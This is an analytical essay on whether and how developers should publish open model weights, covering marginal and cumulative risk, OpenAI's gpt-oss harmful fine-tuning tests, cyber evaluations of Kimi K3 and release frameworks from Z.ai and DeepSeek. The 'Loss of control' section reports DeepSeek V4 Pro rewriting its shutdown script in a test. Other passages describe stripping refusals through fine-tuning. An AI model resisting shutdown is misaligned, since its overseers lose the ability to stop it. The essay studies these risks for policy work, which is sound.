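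Supporters of openness usually conclude that governments should not intervene in a release unless its marginal risk is large. Kapoor and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They wrote that their method cannot weigh the marginal risk against the benefits of release or the disadvantages of keeping a model closed, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### When the baseline moves

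Every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose each release adds 2%, another invented figure, to the risk left by the last. With compounding, the risk rises by about 22% after ten releases and doubles after 35, though each developer could truthfully report having added only 2%. Casper (2025) said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that open models with frontier capabilities were arriving every few weeks. If one a month added 2%, the risk would double in about three years.

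Compounding contributes little to this result, since ten increases, each equal to 2% of the original risk, would add up to 20%. The problem is that each developer compares its model only with the latest ones. This happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor but still met the company's aim of not extending the frontier, because a DeepSeek model scored higher.

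A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that a model no better than existing ones adds no risk, however many such models appear, and that defences improve too. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic, because nobody has shown that a typical release adds 2% or any other fixed amount. But it does not hold when each model is slightly better than the last and defences fall behind.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the accumulation of risk across releases to the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate and then judge each release against that fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning about accumulation. A fixed limit would solve the problem in principle, but it would have to be measurable, and governments have not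 agreed on one.

A moving baseline also gives developers a reason to let someone else publish first. The first developer to publish a model at a new level of capability is counted as adding all of the new risk, while one that publishes an equal model a week later is counted as adding almost none. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both can justify publishing by arguing that their own release would add little risk.

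### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to measure the marginal risk of a release. In August 2025 it published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals.

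According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company assessed risk against both a fixed limit and existing open models. It asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

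Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to search the web and answer specialised biology questions. For some of this training, o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, inserted errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

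For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated networks.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: what biologists know but rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
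| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web search |
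| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below that level. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available, but would not significantly advance it. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the harmful fine-tuning.

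The comparisons were biased in both directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they probably underestimated how much harm those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But in biology they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not use. This version stood in for what an attacker might get out of the public o3 with clever prompts. If such prompts work less well than the researchers assumed, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. In cybersecurity they had no open model for comparison, so they tested how capable gpt-oss was but not how much it added to what people could already download.

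Margins of error on some tests were several percentage points wide, so a developer could publish many models, each 2% more dangerous than the last, and find no clear difference each time. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The difference between models can also be small when all of them are highly capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

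Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without outside oversight, and against "a moving target". SecureBio helped with some of the tests, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The criticism applies even more to the developers of the models OpenAI used for comparison, since none had reported a similar test. OpenAI's result therefore partly depended on the release decisions of companies that had published less evidence about safety than it had.

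### Why the result has aged

Wallace and colleagues' conclusion about cyber risk was reasonable in August 2025 but does not extend to the open models of 2026. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. The models misjudged time limits, misused their tools and abandoned promising approaches. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and developers have spent the past year improving models' ability to carry out such tasks.

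In July 2026, Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no one defending it and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. It also differed from the networks OpenAI had used, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, an open model carried out a whole attack by itself, and its refusals did not stop it from trying.

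Kimi K3's marginal risk depends on which models it is compared with. In a test attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American closed models reached step 28.5, so it did not exceed what existing models could already do. But it was a clear advance for someone who can only use a downloaded model, because GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, had reached step 11. Four closed models had completed the same attack, but the testers had switched off the protections that public users would face. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models, though it solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

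Test scores also leave out price, so two models with equal scores can add very different amounts of risk. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model for the same money. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts on a live system might attract attention, but nobody would notice an attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

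The biology result may have held up better, but there are reasons to doubt it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that are now more than a year old, and by July 2025 it was treating its closed system ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. Their method is still useful, but developers have to repeat it for each new model.

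### What misuse has anyone documented?

The best evidence of added risk concerns sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents in which people used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent. According to Casper, open models are popular for making sexual abuse images of children because they run offline, where almost nobody can moderate them. This evidence is strong because it involves actual victims and it is clear what open models made easier. But it concerns image generators, often small ones, so it is of little help in deciding whether a developer should withhold a large language model.

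Evidence about hacking is more recent and less certain. In August 2026, Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reported that TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm, had found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. TeamT5 said that DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise.

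The increase may have other causes, such as new orders or more staff, and TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers had used. The hackers might also have managed nearly as well with another tool. The finding is therefore good evidence that capable attackers use open models, but weaker evidence of how much the models add. If TeamT5 is right about the cause, however, much of the added harm comes from the time that models save skilled attackers on dull work, and tests of the hardest possible attack do not measure that.

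The evidence on Chinese military use of Meta's models is weaker. AIM Research's *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares* cites a Reuters report that researchers linked to the Chinese army built a tool called ChatBIT from Llama in 2024 to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. This does not show that the tool worked well or that the army needed Llama to build it.

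Casper's count of roughly 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face is evidence of supply and demand, but not of harm. Many users probably want a model that will write violent fiction or won't lecture them. At least one such model was involved in an attack, the intrusion at Prime Intellect.

Public evidence on biological risk still comes mainly from tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the studies offer little reassurance about models that can troubleshoot laboratory work.

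Documented cases probably understate the misuse of open models more than that of closed ones. OpenAI can report on hackers who abuse its service because it can see their requests. When somebody runs a model privately, investigators have to infer its use from the attack itself. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe, but it is not evidence of hidden harm.

### The industry letter and the case for openness

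On 24 July 2026, technology companies and other organizations published an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The letter did not mention China, but Fortune (2026) linked it to a possible American ban on Chinese open models. Many signatories sell chips or computing power, or build products on free models, so they would lose money under such a ban, although that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

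The joint statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026; copy on Microsoft's website) acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can recall published weights. Its signatories argue, like the participants in the Columbia Convening, that openness can still improve safety by allowing outside scrutiny. They are partly right, because AISI's Model Transparency team needs weights for some of its safety research, and scientists can repeat an experiment years later only if the developer has not withdrawn the model. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that some research also requires the training data, which developers rarely publish.

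The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker, because honest users of a flawed program will install the fix, but an attacker who has a dangerous model will keep the old version.

Their argument about defence is stronger. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses first. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot made the same case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A small hospital, for example, is unlikely to be among the trusted defenders who get early access to a restricted closed model.

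However, defenders can often get the capable models they need through a hosted service. Publishing the weights gives attackers the same capabilities at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one usable flaw, whereas a defender has to deal with all of them. An open release therefore favours defence only if defenders use it sooner than attackers do and can repair the flaws they find.

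Privacy and control are the hardest benefits to get without open weights. A hosted service can promise to protect patient records and to keep a model unchanged, but only an organisation that runs the model itself can be sure of both.

Open models also increase competition among companies that build on AI, and they let more people decide how a model should behave. If thousands of products depend on the same few closed models, one failure can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues agree with much of this but doubt that open models will reduce concentration among makers of chips and computing equipment. Nvidia, the chipmaker that promoted the letter most visibly, can therefore support competition among models without facing much more competition itself.

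Poorer countries may have the most to gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which most countries and universities cannot afford. If the weights are published, a local team can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. The low prices that help such teams also help attackers, as AISI's figures show, but there are far fewer attackers.

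Most of these benefits do not depend on the most dangerous models. The signatories recommend keeping frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. A model for medical notes or a neglected language does not need top hacking ability. The case for openness is therefore very strong for most models and weaker for the few most capable ones, although companies in poorer countries have reason to fear that this group will come to include the models they need to compete.

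### The case for restriction

Casper and others who worry about open weights usually begin with the fact that publication can't be undone. Wrongly keeping a model closed only delays its users, so waiting is justified when a model might be dangerous and more testing could settle the question. Waiting forever is not justified, because delay has drawbacks too and a rival's release may make it pointless. Newer models will overtake a published one, but it can still cause harm until defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

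An open model can add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor how people use private copies. Kapoor and colleagues question how reliably developers of closed models can spot misuse, since a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Monitoring is therefore imperfect, but it forces attackers who use a closed model to take precautions they would not need with a private copy of an open one.

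The signatories of the July letter are right that keeping weights private is not safe in itself, because closed models may also leak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed as of December 2025. The report also says that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses that work on similar closed ones. A release may therefore make other companies' models less safe, a danger that comparing the models' abilities would miss.

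Another concern is the spread of dangerous capabilities to non-state groups. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, began mapping how such groups might obtain them in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). Lopez Conte wrote in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) that the risk of open-source AI spreading among malicious non-state groups was growing and that policy was lagging behind innovation.

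The marginal-risk argument partly supports this concern. A powerful state can train its own models or steal someone else's, so a release adds little to what it could do. A criminal gang or terrorist group has fewer alternatives and gains more. But the largest open models need expensive hardware, and a group that rents it from a cloud company loses some of its privacy. The documented hacking and military cases also involve people linked to a state. The argument about non-state groups is a reasonable forecast, but there is less evidence for it so far than there is on sexual images.

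Opponents of restriction have a weaker case in biology when they argue that open models help defenders, because a model cannot repair the human body the way it can repair a program. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks relevant to security, recommends safeguards to keep models from helping any user evade the screening of DNA orders. For some other skills, such as programming laboratory robots, it suggests giving different users different levels of access, which a developer can do with a hosted model but not once the weights are public.

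### Who has to prove what?

The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". On this view, a government must show that open weights have caused harm before it restricts them. Kapoor and colleagues apply a related standard to research, in that they do not accept that open models add risk until someone has compared them with the alternatives.

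Özcan and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Binary* that companies should open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". This puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI partly accepted that burden with gpt-oss, but it decided for itself whether its evidence was good enough.

Neither waiting for demonstrated harm nor demanding proof of safety works in every case. Waiting is sensible when the harm is limited and society can learn from it, as with most fraud. It makes no sense for an engineered epidemic, because the demonstration would be the disaster, and the weights would remain public afterwards. A strict demand for proof of safety would end all open releases, including thousands of harmless ones, because no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to serious harm.

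Demanding more evidence becomes more reasonable as the possible harm grows and as a model moves further ahead of what people can already download. Tse and colleagues propose a similar rule, which would require the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This threshold is too high, because Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models and still gave the public an ability that no downloadable model had offered before. The developer of the first open model at a new level of dangerous capability should have to show what attackers gain from it. If a model only matches others already available, the burden of proof can reasonably fall on those who want to restrict it, as long as somebody is keeping track of the total risk.

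## How do developers decide whether to publish weights?

In late 2026, the company that trained a model still decides in most cases whether the evidence is good enough to publish its weights, within any limits set by its country's law. A burden of proof has little effect if the party that carries it also makes that judgment. Developers have described how they will decide, at first in general pledges and more recently in procedures specific to open weights.

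### What companies pledged in 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds above which it would consider those risks intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

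The signatories made no separate promise about publishing weights. They agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from theft, but that concerns weights a company wants to keep. Their general commitments cover publishing because it is a form of deployment, so the developer has to keep the risk below its threshold using only safeguards that still work on someone else's computer. On this reading the pledge is strict, but each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that counts the filters on its website as a safeguard can easily justify publishing.

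Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the first 16. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body that works under government guidance, published its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had now joined both pledges. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose more about their safety work. The commitments cover both open and closed models. However, the companies did not promise to set a risk threshold above which they would withhold a model, so a developer could run every test, get an alarming result and still publish the weights without violating the commitments.

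Companies that signed the Seoul pledge, including Mistral and Meta, still behaved differently. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found that some developers had robust safety protocols while others had no structured framework at all. Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre, still found large differences in July 2025. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta had a fuller framework, updated in February 2025, which ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack unless Meta first reduced the risk. Meta then released Llama 4, its most advanced open-weight series, without publishing any assessment of it against that framework. Meta had never promised to disclose such assessments, so outsiders could not tell whether it had made one.

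Meta's current document is the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Tse and colleagues cite it as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

Some of the variation is reasonable, because "open-weight developer" covers companies with very different products and aims. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times the size of others. One developer seemed mainly interested in making a small model cheap and efficient, while another was explicitly working towards artificial general intelligence. A procedure strict enough for the most ambitious developer would waste effort at a company with a small, cheap model. But Özcan and colleagues criticised the lack of a common standard for telling these cases apart, and of any way to verify that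 a company follows its own framework.

### The four factors

Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to supply such a standard in November 2026 with their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many procedures in the general version assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or return to an earlier version. Tse and colleagues replaced the procedures that fail once the weights are public. The new framework covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, so it does not apply to most developers.

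A developer who follows the framework first lists the harms that publication could make worse. The developer then applies thresholds that Tse and colleagues took from the general framework. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that stronger safety measures are needed. Four factors determine how close a model is to these lines.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including who supervises it. A company that hosts a model knows a good deal about this setting, but one that publishes the weights has to assume that people will run the model anywhere, for any purpose and under any country's rules.

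The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user by their resources. Ordinary users rely on published tricks to get past refusals and don't change the weights. Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and free fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain the entire model and build it into an automated system. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Assessing these groups separately would be a mistake, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download.

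A model's enabling capability is what it can contribute to a particular harm. Developers can measure this for a closed model with all safeguards in place, because users will get the model in that form. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning it, which is a more demanding test than measuring what a skilled user could get from it. Testers have to attack the weights in every way such an actor might, by retraining, editing, compressing or merging them, and outside auditors need full access to the weights to do the same.

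Tse and colleagues say developers should design tests for open release instead of borrowing those for closed models, a principle they took from *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, June 2026). They also ask for new tests whenever a developer changes the training data, training methods, tools a model can use or way it is released. A company that has tested a model for its own website would therefore have to test it again before publishing the weights.

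Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Companies add to it by repairing software quickly, and laboratories by screening DNA orders. Publishing a model can also improve resilience if defenders put it to use faster than attackers do.

The first three factors together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more than that. Tse and colleagues give no formula and want developers to make a "holistic judgment" of all four factors. But they insist that open weights cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model would, because more people can misuse them and nobody supervises their use.

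The judgement puts the model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even from copies altered to remove refusals. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, so the developer restricts access to vetted researchers, offers a hosted service while it studies the risk, or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

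### One model as a service and as a download

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. It tests the model on 20 simulated corporate networks, and decides that breaking into five would cross its yellow line and breaking into 12 its red line. The numbers are invented, and the framework contains no limits of this kind.

| | Offered as a service | Published as a download |
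|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The company checks accounts, filters requests and can switch the model off | Anyone can run it anywhere without filters |
| Threat source | Attackers who get past the account checks and risk losing access | All four kinds of user, including people who download an altered copy |
| Enabling capability | 4 of 20 networks, with every safeguard in place | 14 of 20 networks, after testers have fine-tuned it for attacks |
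| Societal resilience | Defenders can warn the company, which can block an attack method for every user | Defenders have to repair every vulnerable system themselves |
| Zone | Green | Red |

The same model can pass a developer's safety assessment when hosted and fail it when released for download. When the company hosts the model, its safeguards keep attackers from using most of the model's abilities. Some of those safeguards run on the company's servers and aren't included in the download, and fine-tuning can remove the others.

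The hosted model deserves its green rating only if the testers tried hard to get past the safeguards. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people have misused closed models too, and that customers can sometimes override refusals through companies' fine-tuning services. If determined testers could get the hosted model into nine networks, the service would also belong in the yellow zone.

The company now has two ways to make publishing the weights acceptable. It can change the model, for example by retraining it on filtered data, and hope that the fine-tuned version breaks into far fewer networks. Or it can wait for society's defenses to improve. If security teams use the hosted version to find and fix the weaknesses it exploits, the same weights may be safe to publish a year later.

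Waiting is hard to put into practice, because the framework ties the threshold to the resilience of the "receiving society", and a published model has no single receiving society. A bank in Singapore may repair its software in a week, while a rural hospital elsewhere is still running a system that nobody maintains. If a developer publishes once the best-prepared country is ready, it exposes all the others, but if it waits for the least prepared, it may never publish. Tse and colleagues do not resolve this. They expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because some will tolerate more risk than others, so two companies can both follow the framework and put the same model into different zones.

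### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control among the harms that publication can make worse. This category covers models that escape human direction, for example by copying themselves or resisting shutdown. They leave it out because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this danger compared with a hosted service, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Developers still have to consider loss of control, because the general framework's red lines for it remain in place, but they get no advice on how publishing a model's weights changes the danger.

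Their reason is sensible but incomplete. A model's tendency to resist shutdown is the same wherever it runs, and resistance may be most dangerous in the developer's own data centre because of the vast computing power there.

But Concordia AI, the framework's co-author, published a result in the same month that weakens this reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script much more often without DeepSeek's guardrails, and people who download the weights get the model without those guardrails. This is some evidence that publishing weights affects the risk of loss of control, though it comes from one model in an artificial test, and users can install their own filters.

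### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release before the framework appeared. In August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 had abilities that could help both defenders and attackers, so it would open access gradually. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through an API for other companies' software. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

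Tse and colleagues, including three Z.ai employees, present this as a good example. They argue that the useful question is often which channel to release a model through, not whether to release it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, also favours staged release. It published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* two weeks before Z.ai's statement, and Tse and colleagues cite it in support of releasing in stages, which lets developers and defenders observe at each step how people take up the model.

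Each stage produces a different kind of information. Security partners can find out what the model can do, but they have no wish to misuse it. Once anyone can open an account, attackers appear and the developer learns which tricks they use against its filters. Nobody learns how attackers will alter the weights until the attackers have them, unless some of the partners get the weights early and try altering them. A staged release can therefore go well up to the last stage and still give little warning about tampering.

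Publishing the weights as the last stage also poses a problem. The framework recommends staged release for the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only while further protection is in place, and publishing the weights ends most of that protection. The last stage is justified only if the model has moved into the green zone by then; otherwise, the stages have only postponed the harm. The model may have moved because tests showed it to be less dangerous than Z.ai feared, or because defenders repaired enough weaknesses.

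Z.ai gave some defenders a head start before it released the weights, which is better than publishing them on the first day. Anthropic also gave some defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not release the weights. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Z.ai's head start was long enough, because the company did not tie the release to any measure of how much defenders had repaired.

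### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek had a poor reputation for openness about safety before it wrote its policy. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety. DeepSeek may have done more testing than it disclosed. According to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the South China Morning Post had learned from unnamed sources that DeepSeek quietly assessed the risks its models posed to public safety and social stability, but the company did not publish the results.

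On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's assessment came out, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The fullest account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reports that DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but for the first time stated conditions under which it would not publish them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model on its own service and for publishing its weights.

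DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. In each area, its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

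The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do is useful for accidents but much less so for misuse of published weights, because an attacker can change a model's tendencies by fine-tuning it. Capabilities should therefore count for far more than tendencies when developers assess the risk of misuse.

DeepSeek then compares the model in each area with two groups of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models that companies offer through an interface. The result is a tier for each area:

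| Tier | How the model compares in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
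| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the committee must also approve |

Overall rankings play no part, because a model with average general ability could still be the best in the world at manipulation. Separate tiers would show this. DeepSeek uses the general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the red-line analysis. In L2 it also prefers safeguards that keep working after release, which in practice favours filtering the training data over refusals.

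Suppose that a model's tier depended only on its score on Epoch AI's cyber index, and that the best open score was GLM-5.3's 160 and the best closed score was 175 (an invented figure). A new DeepSeek model that scored 158 would be in L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without any red-line analysis. A model that scored 165 would be in L2, and one that scored 176 would be in L3.

If a rival's published model has already crossed a red line, a DeepSeek model just below it may have crossed the line too, but it would not undergo the analysis that would reveal this. Once DeepSeek has published its 165, another company with a similar policy could publish 164 by the ordinary route, so each release would lower the requirements for the next. DeepSeek partly anticipated the problem by requiring its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with how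 severe, likely and uncertain the harm is. But there is no sign that a high cumulative figure would move a model out of L1.

The boundary of L3, the strictest tier, is similarly ambiguous. If DeepSeek counts restricted models such as Mythos Preview among the leading closed ones, rather than only models that any customer can use, its own models have to be stronger before they reach L3.

DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have been in L1, given how Concordia AI rated its capabilities. The tiers rank models by what they can do rather than what they tend to do, so its interference with the shutdown script would not have led to a stricter review.

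In its test without guardrails, DeepSeek switches off the filters around the hosted model and runs the evaluations again, but the refusals trained into the weights remain. Someone who downloads the model can remove those too, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm. Tse and colleagues would require developers to take that further step when testing. DeepSeek's test is a clear improvement on testing the hosted service alone, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the model after removing the refusals.

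ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, law, policy, model development, product and operations, and can invite outside experts. In each future model card, the document that describes a model to its users, DeepSeek has to state which risks it evaluated, summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing. DeepSeek did not promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, and it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits.

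DeepSeek also wants its licences and terms of use to cover the harms it has identified, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on their use.

The policy's current status is uncertain. By 4 December, the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which had to describe its contents from copies that users had saved. The company may be correcting a detail or reconsidering the whole policy. Many developers had responded to the policy by asking whether DeepSeek was about to give up open weights, though the text did not suggest this.

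### Tools and alliances that companies share

A careful developer can also make it easier for others to use its published model safely. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with support from companies including Google and OpenAI. It builds free tools for finding and handling harmful content, which smaller companies would otherwise have to buy or develop themselves. In October 2025, with ROOST's help, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks whether a text breaks a website's own written rules.

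Shared tools address the Columbia Convening's complaint about scattered filters, and other companies can use them as a starting point for their own safety systems. Like all published filters, they are barely relevant to whether a developer should release a model that attackers want.

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter in favour of open weights. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement for its argument that open models help defenders respond to attacks without depending on a few closed suppliers. The alliance is mainly relevant to the resilience factor. If its members help defenders respond faster, developers can safely publish somewhat more capable models. Developers therefore have reason to measure defenders' response times before each release, but such measurements are still rare.

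Companies that host published models could also cooperate. Most people who download weights get them from Hugging Face, GitHub or the Chinese site ModelScope, and these sites could ask for identification before providing a sensitive model. Tse and colleagues regard such checks as one of the main controls left after release. They also concede that users often upload altered copies without the original restrictions, and one website with lax checks is enough to defeat the checks on all the others.

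Some companies try to make the model itself less dangerous before publishing its weights. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three or four large developers now treat this as a normal step before publication, although Moonshot's results suggest that it reduces the danger only modestly.

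### Does each company still judge itself?

Özcan and colleagues objected that safety efforts were voluntary and depended on the company, and that nobody could verify them. More than a year later, most of the objection holds:

| Developer and release | Testing before the weights came out | Who decided | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | None published under Meta's own framework | Meta | The weights, but no assessment |
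| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity, with some tests by SecureBio | OpenAI, advised by its own safety group | A detailed study of methods and results |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Evaluation by vetted security partners, followed by wider hosted access | Z.ai | A public statement about the stages |
| DeepSeek, future models (policy of 2026) | Tests without the service's filters in four areas | DeepSeek's committee from L2 upward | A summary of results and reasons in the model card |

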